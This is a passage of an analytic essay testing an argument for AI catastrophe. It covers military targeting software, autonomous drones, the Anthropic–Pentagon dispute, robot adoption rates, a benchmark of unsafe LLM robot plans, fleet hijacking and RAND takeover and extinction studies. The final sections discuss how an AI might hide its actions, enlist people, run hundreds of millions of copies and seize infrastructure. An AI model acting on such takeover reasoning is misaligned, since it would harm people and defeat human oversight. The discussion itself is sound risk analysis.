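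No public evidence shows that the scores alone led to anyone's death. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept published alongside the first, lists the courier models as one input among many, including simpler checks for frequent SIM swapping or phones that are often switched off. It also calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the resulting travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is much more likely that people used such scores as one of several sources when making decisions. This seems right, but human approval adds very little if the person approves whatever the software puts forward, and outsiders can't tell how much weight the scores carried while the details stay secret.

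### Lavender and the Gospel

More is known, or at least alleged, about how officers treated software recommendations in Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. The main source is the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. His article *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) describes a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *"Lavender"* (2024) describes one that recommends people as targets.

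According to Abraham's sources, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The inputs resembled SKYNET's. Abraham cites a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests features such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Early in the war, the officers said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another program tracked marked men and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, where bombing them was easier and more likely to kill their families.

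The sources said the army approved wide use of the lists after it checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the people in the sample were militants. Unlike SKYNET's 0.008%, this figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, so no base-rate calculation is needed. If 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake.

Officers then reviewed the names, which formally kept a human in the loop. One source said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. A check that short could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who merely had the same name as a militant or had inherited his phone. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, may partly explain such brief checks, but the officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.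 The cut-off score was adjustable, and lowering it made the list longer.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law. It also describes the Gospel as a tool that helps analysts, who make the decision. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend only twenty seconds on it. But Abraham's account of the practice relies on anonymous sources, and no outside body has published an audit that could settle the dispute.

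The Gospel's most important effect may have been to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 a day with the new system during fighting in 2021. An office that could carefully examine one target a week would need many more staff, or would have to examine each target much more quickly, to keep up.

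### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

In Gaza, a person still had to approve a strike on a target from the list. In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both armies a reason to let weapons complete an attack without a pilot. A typical small attack drone sends video to its pilot, who steers it into a target by radio. Jamming is often strongest close to the target, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most.

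The usual software remedy for a lost link is *terminal guidance*. The pilot flies the drone towards a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the video. Software on the drone then finds the truck in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone keeps steering towards the truck, because the camera, processor and motor are all on board.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of attacks that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate comes from the field, not from a controlled trial, but even half that gain would greatly help an army short of pilots. She also found that Ukraine's systems were only partly autonomous and that people still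 made the decision to attack.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and said it could search for and select targets on its own using an onboard AI computer. The agency belongs to one side in the war. Parts recovered from a wreck can show that a drone carried a powerful processor and a camera, but they are weaker evidence of how often or how well it selected targets without a person.

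Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable, either, because both armies also fly drones that pilots control through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact. Commanders in Ukraine have adopted autonomy where it helped them hit targets and used cable where that worked better.

### What the rules require

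The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last 300 metres with no radio link. It would be autonomous if it could select and attack the truck by itself.

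The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous systems before development and again before use in the field. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A commander who decides to release a weapon into a certain area for a certain hour has exercised judgement, even if nobody approves the individual targets. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear as a requirement, although people often assume it does.

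Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks have produced non-binding principles but no treaty on autonomous weapons. An expert group has until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. It decides by consensus, so a few military powers can delay it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that function without human control.

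The ordinary laws of war apply in the meantime. One of them, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A one-in-ten chance of being a courier would be a great deal of doubt. As Just Security pointed out, however, the Pentagon's law of war manual of the time rejected this presumption as a legal duty. (The Pentagon revised the manual in 2023 to say that commanders must presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.)

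### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A random forest can score phones and a tracking program can follow a truck, but neither can do the other's task. The convergence argument is about general AI. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over how far a general-purpose model may be used in weapons.

Anthropic held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, but it declined, and in March Pentagon head Pete Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

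Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. The company does not object to military work as such. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reporting that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran during the dispute.

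The Pentagon argues that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. An elected government is accountable for how it fights, and Congress does not approve a supplier's terms of service. The government's lawyers added that commanders might not know which tasks Claude would carry out, and that the restrictions could disable a military system during an operation. These are serious reasons for the military not to depend on Claude, but weaker reasons to bar every contractor from using it in any defence work.

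Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one law "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but the judges held that the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 10 November, with the request still pending, a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the court to refuse it, according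 to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

These rulings concern speech, procedure and procurement, not whether general-purpose models should control weapons. Another supplier could accept the terms that Anthropic turned down, so one company's refusal can slow the adoption of general-purpose AI in autonomous weapons but can't prevent it unless competitors also refuse or a government writes the limit into law.

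### Integration without conflict

The American phone-tracking strikes fell short of the integration in premise 1, because people carried the results from one stage to the next and could stop the process at any point. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender came closer, because an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name is mostly passing it along. A drone with terminal guidance needs no person between the stages, but only within one small machine and for the last few seconds of its flight.

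Parts of premise 1 are already true, but the whole is not yet. Software already produces target lists from the data of millions of people, and drones already steer themselves into targets. Connecting the two looks like a fairly ordinary engineering project. They remain separate mostly because armies don't trust the results enough or have rules against it. Both the trust and the rules can change quickly in a war, as the response to jamming suggests. Nor does the connection have to wait for more intelligent AI, since a random forest is a decades-old method that uses only the data in its table.

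These cases don't support premise 4, conflict between a system and its operators. SKYNET was performing its assigned task badly when it gave a journalist a high score, as was Lavender when it marked a man who had inherited a militant's phone. The NSA could have raised SKYNET's cut-off or deleted the program, and nothing in the software would have worked against the change. According to the officers, the people in charge in Gaza lowered Lavender's cut-off because they wanted more targets. If that is right, the deaths that followed resulted from human decisions about how many mistakes to accept.

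The dispute over Claude was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, over whose instructions the model should follow. It can look like a conflict between a machine and its users, because the Pentagon feared that the model would refuse orders in the field, but Anthropic had trained the model's restrictions into it on purpose and told its customer about them. Premise 4 needs evidence of a system that worked against the instructions of everyone responsible for it, and a phone-scoring program has no means of doing that.

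## How fast AI is being put into machines

Two armies responded to jamming by letting drones steer themselves within a few years. Taxi companies, hospitals and households have less reason to hurry, and they own many of the machines that a general AI might use. One of the two main objections to the convergence argument therefore holds that AI will enter the physical world over decades, and that people will use that time to find and correct its faults.

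In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe four stages in the spread of AI: *invention* of a method; *innovation*, which turns the method into products; *adoption*, when people decide to use the products; and *diffusion*, when use spreads through society and organisations rearrange themselves. Invention can be fast, but they expect the later stages to take decades, as they did with electricity. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned entire factories around it.

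### What a robot needs before it can go to work

Robots that do physical work have to be reliable. A chatbot that gives a good answer 95 times out of 100 is useful, but a kitchen robot with the same success rate would drop two of the forty dishes it handles each day. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what an AI system can do and what it can do reliably the "capability-reliability gap".

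Closing that gap takes training data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but that took over two decades because each round of driving had to be safe before the next could be larger. Narayanan says in slides for a World Bank conference that "learning from the internet is over" and AI now has to learn by doing.

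Hardware has become less of an obstacle. Phones made sensors cheap, and in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) similarly credits electric scooters for strong motors and high-capacity batteries. Hands are the big exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects deployed robots' dexterity to stay "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

A robot also has to meet safety standards, and some of these don't suit new machines. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. A walking humanoid uses its motors to balance, so cutting the power could make it fall on someone. Either makers need to find another way to stop it or regulators need to change the standard.

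Finally, the buyer has to be willing to reorganise work around the robot. A warehouse manager, for example, may have to move shelves, retrain staff and find a mechanic before the robot saves any money.

All this makes slow adoption likely, and people sometimes use the delay to correct faults. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests, but use in hospitals showed that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data partly revealed the answer.

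The limits on adopting AI are probably weakest in the organisations that have the most weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor found that programs for high-stakes decisions about individuals rarely use anything as complex as a random forest. But the NSA's SKYNET was a random forest, and the agency ran it on 55 million phones. An intelligence agency working in secret has no customers who can leave, and it faces far less outside scrutiny than a hospital.

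### Thirty-three years to a driverless taxi

Self-driving cars are the best test of the argument that integration is slow, because they are robots already in public use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007 a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, convinced many people that such cars could be practical. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, in 2012. Waymo opened paid driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

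That is 33 years from the Munich prototype, or 13 from the race. For tasks that other robots can already do in a demonstration, something closer to 13 years seems more likely. The longer figure includes two decades in which computers were too slow and machine learning too weak for the job, and today's robots start with much better computers and machine learning.

Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo went from serving five major US cities in 2025 to fifteen by September 2026, when it provided over half a million paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, although Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

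Waymo still has only about 4,000 cars. Bloomberg estimated that over 1,200 of them were in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles in September, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a report cited by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,302 vehicles on Texas's register of automated vehicles on 11 November 2026, and Waymo had 1,297. Tesla had 739 a month earlier. The register doesn't record how many of the cars carry passengers, or whether a safety worker rides along.

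The cars also need people. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three crews that support Waymo's service. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff give cars commands, such as telling one to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers get about $20 each time they deal with a physical problem, such as a door a passenger left open.

With this help, the safety record is very good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

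This comparison is Waymo's own and covers only the roads where the company chose to drive. In May 2026 Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents. The withdrawal supports the slow-integration argument, because the company found a weakness while it had thousands of cars rather than millions. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, is another example. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in 2024.

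Governments can shorten the delay that certification causes, and companies are lobbying for them to do so. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the US transportation secretary asked Congress in July to lift caps on deployment and override differing state laws. In April, California added oversight of driverless vehicles but also allowed heavy ones on its roads, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

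### How Brooks scores his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published sceptical forecasts, with dates, about self-driving cars, robots and space travel. He has scored them every year since. In the summer of 2026 he counted several as correct before their deadlines, because he thought they could no longer turn out wrong in the months that remained.

| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | His date | His scoring in 2026 |
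|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct; no solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Correct; no plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Costly product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | Still open; no laboratory demonstration |

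This is a good record compared with other predictions of the time, many of which were wildly optimistic. It is weaker evidence of how long technologies take to arrive, because a "not before" forecast fails only if the technology arrives early. A forecast about a package robot would be correct even if the robot never arrived. Brooks seems aware of this and says he was a little too optimistic overall.

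He may also have judged the taxi forecast too soon. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and he ruled out a further fivefold increase to fifty in 2027. Waymo had already reached fifteen by September. Fifty cities by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely, but it would now require only a little more than tripling.

### Robots shipped and robots at work

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same seam on one car after another. They work for hours without anyone steering them, but they are fixed in place and can do little else.

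Humanoids are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, while IDC, another research firm, put the figure closer to 18,000. Both figures count all deliveries, whether the robots fold clothes, are used in university laboratories or dance at trade fairs.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. He said a remote operator was controlling them whenever they handled objects in front of a live audience. Their batteries lasted minutes, and companies also planned to use remote operators in customers' homes. His claim about practical work is slightly too harsh, because the American company Agility Robotics had humanoids carrying plastic boxes in a Georgia warehouse from 2024. But Agility's chief technology officer said in December 2025 that the company had been trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does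 useful work.

Humanoid robots have improved quickly at some tasks. The Rundown AI's *Humanoid smokes half-marathon record* reports that the winning robot's time in Beijing's half-marathon fell from 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds in 2026, faster than the human world record. About 40% of the more than 100 robots ran autonomously, while people steered the rest remotely. But running along a clear lane is much easier than tidying a cluttered bedroom. Factories also aren't rushing to use humanoids. Kia plans to put them in its US plants in 2029, according to The Road to Autonomy's *The Moon Before Manhattan*.

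Most robots that work unsupervised in homes are simple machines, and few people worry that they will take over. One of Brooks's companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, thousands of times the number of humanoids shipped in 2025.

Small numbers can grow quickly, however. If the number of robots multiplies by $g$ every year, the time needed to get from $N_0$ robots to $N$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(N/N_0)}{\ln g}$$

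If there are 20,000 humanoid robots and the number doubles every year, it will reach 5 million, slightly more than the number of industrial robots in 2024, in about 8 years. If it triples every year, it will take about 5 years. Starting from Omdia's figure of 13,000 adds about seven months with doubling and five months with tripling.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting figure. Brooks's example of very high sustained growth in a complex technology is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches rose about 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, 20,000 humanoids would take 17 years to become 5 million. Waymo reportedly plans to grow much faster, about fourfold a year, which would turn 4,000 cars into 5 million in a little over five years if that rate continued. But the plan covers only the next 14 months, so it is poor evidence of growth after that.

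Each of these machines may need some human help, which would also limit growth. If one remote operator could look after ten humanoids, 5 million humanoids working at once would need 500,000 operators on duty. Brooks expects that how often people have to intervene will determine whether robotaxis make money. The intervention rate is also a useful measure of how much work robots do on their own.

### Plans that work and still cause harm

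A robot can hurt somebody while successfully finishing its task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for this risk with DESPITE, a collection of 12,279 planning tasks. Each task gives the model a situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table would achieve the goal, but shutting it in a drawer would also achieve it and be safer for the child.

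The model isn't told which actions count as dangerous and has to infer this from the situation. A separate program then simulates the plan one action at a time. It checks whether the plan achieves the goal and whether any action breaks a hidden safety rule, such as one against leaving a knife where a child can reach it. The program always gives the same verdict on the same plan, whereas many earlier tests used a second language model as the judge, and its verdicts can vary.

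Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview found a workable plan for all but 0.4% of them, but its plans were dangerous for over 28%. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety record, but almost one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Just over half of the workable plans from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dangerous.

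Bigger models were much better at planning, but only slightly better at avoiding danger. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a workable plan and $A$ the share in which the model avoids danger, whether or not its plan works, the share of tasks it completes safely is close to

$$S \approx F \times A$$

Meta's small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, found a workable plan for 0.5% of tasks and avoided danger in 41.4%. The version with 405 billion parameters found a workable plan for 52.5% and avoided danger in 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of tasks completed safely, which rises from about 0.2% for the small model to about 27% for the large one. The share completed dangerously also rises, from about 0.3% to about 25%. The small model did little harm mostly because it rarely found a workable plan.

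These percentages don't predict accidents in real homes, because every task contained a possible danger. The dangers also included bad manners, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, since three proprietary reasoning models, including GPT-5, already avoided danger in 71% to 81% of cases.

A plan that passes such a test can still go wrong in the physical world. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that plans in words leave out forces, friction and timing. A movement that is safe with a dry glass can be dangerous with a wet one. Small errors can also build up, so that a series of individually safe steps leads to an accident.

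This research supports the claim that reliable robots will take years, but it also weakens the argument that robots won't sell until they are reliable. Customers quickly notice if a robot can't clear the table, but they may not notice that it leaves knives within a child's reach until the child picks one up.

### One update for the whole fleet

The number of machines also doesn't show how quickly their behaviour can change. A company may take ten years to build a fleet of vehicles, but it can replace the software in all of them within days.

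A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how having people check a car's decisions can both help and hurt. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check when its fleet was small, and it had worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals in a day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes intersections blocked by waiting cars. Waymo then announced fleet-wide updates to let the cars proceed more decisively.

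Slow growth limited the disruption. A fleet of perhaps a thousand cars caused traffic jams, while a million could have stopped traffic across the state. Yet years of careful operation did not reveal the fault, which appeared only when many cars needed help at once. The fix also removed some human oversight from every car, and a serious error in an update like that would have been in every car too.

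Machines under common control share weaknesses as well as improvements. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that in September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robot models from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw could in principle let an attack spread from one robot to another. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. The company had had several months to correct the flaw but did little before the disclosure.

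The same channel could also make machines more general. A robot that a shop buys in 2027 to stack shelves could receive a much more capable model in 2030 without the shop buying or rearranging anything. Brooks replies that even software typically takes 20 years to spread, because businesses wait to see how it works for others. He gives the example of Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Updates to connected robots may spread faster than that, because they can be installed without each owner deciding to adopt them.

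This has technical limits. A new model may not suit an old gripper, as the tests of π0.5 on an unfamiliar arm showed. Brooks points out that the largest language models need over a terabyte of memory, too much for the cheap computers inside many machines. A manufacturer can run the model in a data centre instead, but then all its robots depend on one remote service, which increases common control.

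The slow pace of the past may also be a poor guide to general AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the suggestion that a system with strong general skills would need less real-world practice to learn each new job. Physical Intelligence folded shirts with arms that had never folded one, which is some evidence for this, but its trouble with the air fryer is evidence against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that effects that start out gradual needn't stay that way. Waymo fits that pattern. In 2025, 13 years after Brooks's first ride, it served only five major cities, and it then added ten more in less than a year.

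Narayanan and Kapoor limit the scope of their argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They mean human attackers, but the point would also apply to an AI system that broke into machines that other people had bought and installed. Slow adoption limits how many machines such an intruder could reach, but does little to protect those already connected.

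### Losing influence slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in the slow adoption of AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly risks strikes, lost revenue or an army that won't obey.

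If AI can do more of this work, these institutions need people less. Competition pushes them in that direction, since a company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear that its army would lose for the same reason. Each decision to replace people can be sensible by itself. But companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to weaken laws, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People could end up with very little say over their future even if no AI system attacks them or disobeys an order.

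Robots would extend this process to physical labour. Perlo and colleagues argue that robots could make employers less responsive to workers and leave everyone else dependent on the robots' owners. This would be especially serious for necessities such as food and shelter, which people have always needed each other's strength to produce.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that machines don't yet do, and a growing share of work to consist of controlling AI. People and organisations would then keep control even in a highly automated economy. Even people who lose their economic usefulness don't automatically lose power. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but have great political influence in many democracies, because they vote and own property.

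Both points depend on people's decisions continuing to have an effect. Supervisors have influence if they can stop a system, but not if they approve everything it proposes. Pensioners' votes count because officials, courts and police carry out the results of elections, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those jobs, among others. The objection shows that gradual disempowerment is avoidable, which those who warn of it don't deny.

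This process would be closer to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control than to Skynet, because it involves no conflict between a system and its operators and no catastrophic use of force. It is still relevant to premise 5, because a society that had handed its power stations, farms and police work to machines over forty years might find it very hard to switch them off, no matter how long it had to prepare.

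## Whether a takeover would need robots

Robots are still scarce and clumsy, but that is reassuring only if an AI system would need them to do serious harm. Premise 3 of the convergence argument is about an AI system's reach, which includes people and ordinary computers as well as robots.

In *Robot Apocalypse*, which dates from about 2012, Randall Munroe imagined what would happen if every existing machine attacked humanity at once, with no new technology. Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, once worked on robots at NASA, and the experience convinced him that most robots would break down or get stuck against a wall. In his scenario, laboratory robots charge at the door and fall over, and most of those that get out attack a paper towel dispenser. Phones run up credit card bills, make piercing noises and buzz towards the edge of the table to fall on somebody's toe. Factory robots can't leave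 their places. Most cars are parked and empty, and have no way to find a victim.

Cars already on the road are more dangerous, mainly to the people inside. Munroe estimates how many there are in the United States at any moment from the distance Americans drive and their average speed:

$$\frac{3\times10^{12}\ \text{miles per year}}{30\ \text{miles per hour}\times 8{,}766\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 11\ \text{million cars}$$

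He rounds this to ten million and expects a heavy but not decisive toll. Military drones do real damage until they run out of fuel and missiles.

Nuclear weapons are the serious danger. People still have to turn the keys to launch them, but those people rely on computers to carry and display information, and a compromised computer can show them an attack that isn't happening. Some officers would doubt their screens, as a few have in real false alarms, but Munroe is sure that others would follow the order to launch.

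Some of this is out of date. Robotaxis can navigate without a driver, though the few thousand in service are a tiny fraction of ten million moving cars. Humanoids can run a half-marathon, and a small attack drone can finish its dive after the pilot loses the link. The most outdated assumption is that the machines would attack blindly. A program that can plan several steps ahead would gain more from using a phone to write messages or operate a banking app than from dropping it on someone's foot.

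### Three degrees of reach

Munroe's machines would be hopeless as an army but could still start a nuclear war, so "reach" has to cover three different abilities. The lowest degree is *causing a disaster*, which takes access to something dangerous, perhaps for only an hour. *Holding power over people* means making them obey for years against their will, which takes knowledge of what they are doing and threats or rewards that keep working. *Surviving without people* means keeping computers powered, repaired and replaced when nobody works for the system any more, which takes a large part of an industrial economy.

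Premise 3 requires only the ability to cause a disaster. A Skynet-style outcome also requires that people cannot regain control, so the system must have power over them or be very good at hiding. It doesn't need to be able to survive without people, although the Skynet of the films can, because it runs its own factories.

Robots would make disasters easier to cause. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from working for an attacker. The attacker could be a criminal stalking one family, or a hostile state or rogue AI striking infrastructure. In the paper's example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering a million people nearby and disrupting a third of US container shipping. This is a scenario,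 not a forecast, and it assumes someone can hijack many machines at once. Vermeer and colleagues add that a hacked Roomba can do much less than a hacked humanoid, and recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires.

But an attacker can also reach power stations and water systems through a network, without robots. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. The players, who included current and former government officials, doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale, and wanted to know which ones it could shut down individually. The exercise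 is no evidence that such an attack is possible, because its designers decided what the agents could do. But the difficulty of shutting systems down is real, since a city that switches off the controls of its water supply has to run the pumps by hand or go without water.

### Killing everyone and ruling everyone

Another RAND team studied how an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate climate change. They considered only whether an AI would be able to kill everyone and set aside its possible motives.

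Vermeer's team judged that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, people are so numerous and live so far apart that some would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter and be able to rebuild the species.

An AI that used disease would face the same problem. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's finding that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. By that stage of a pandemic, human helpers would be dying and the infrastructure that AI runs on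 would almost certainly be shutting down. The team couldn't say whether this was a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out.

Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The difficulty is running a huge chemical industry to make them without anyone noticing. The researchers weren't sure what AI would contribute.

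They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the researchers were guessing at the plans of something much smarter than they are. This is a fair objection to the choice of three routes, but a weaker one to the obstacles within them, because the number of warheads and the distance between villages don't depend on how clever the attacker is.

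The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it can take as long as it likes to do anything else. RAND's test is demanding, since even the nuclear war that Skynet starts would not meet it.

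In the Dutch example, however, the threat worked because the German army was already in the country. The occupation that followed relied on soldiers, police and Dutch officials who kept going to work. To rule a country, an AI would need people willing to enforce its orders or machines that could enforce them.

### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI systems could get that help even if they started without bodies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, he sets aside why they might attack and considers whether they would win. He assumes that each system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but not that it is smarter than people.

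Their advantage is numbers. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to train the first such system and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run a copy. A year has about $3.15\times10^{7}$ seconds, so the computing that went into training would be enough to run this many copies for a year:

$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times10^{7}} \approx 300\ \text{million}$$

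That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money from software, research or trading and spend it on hardware to run more copies. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

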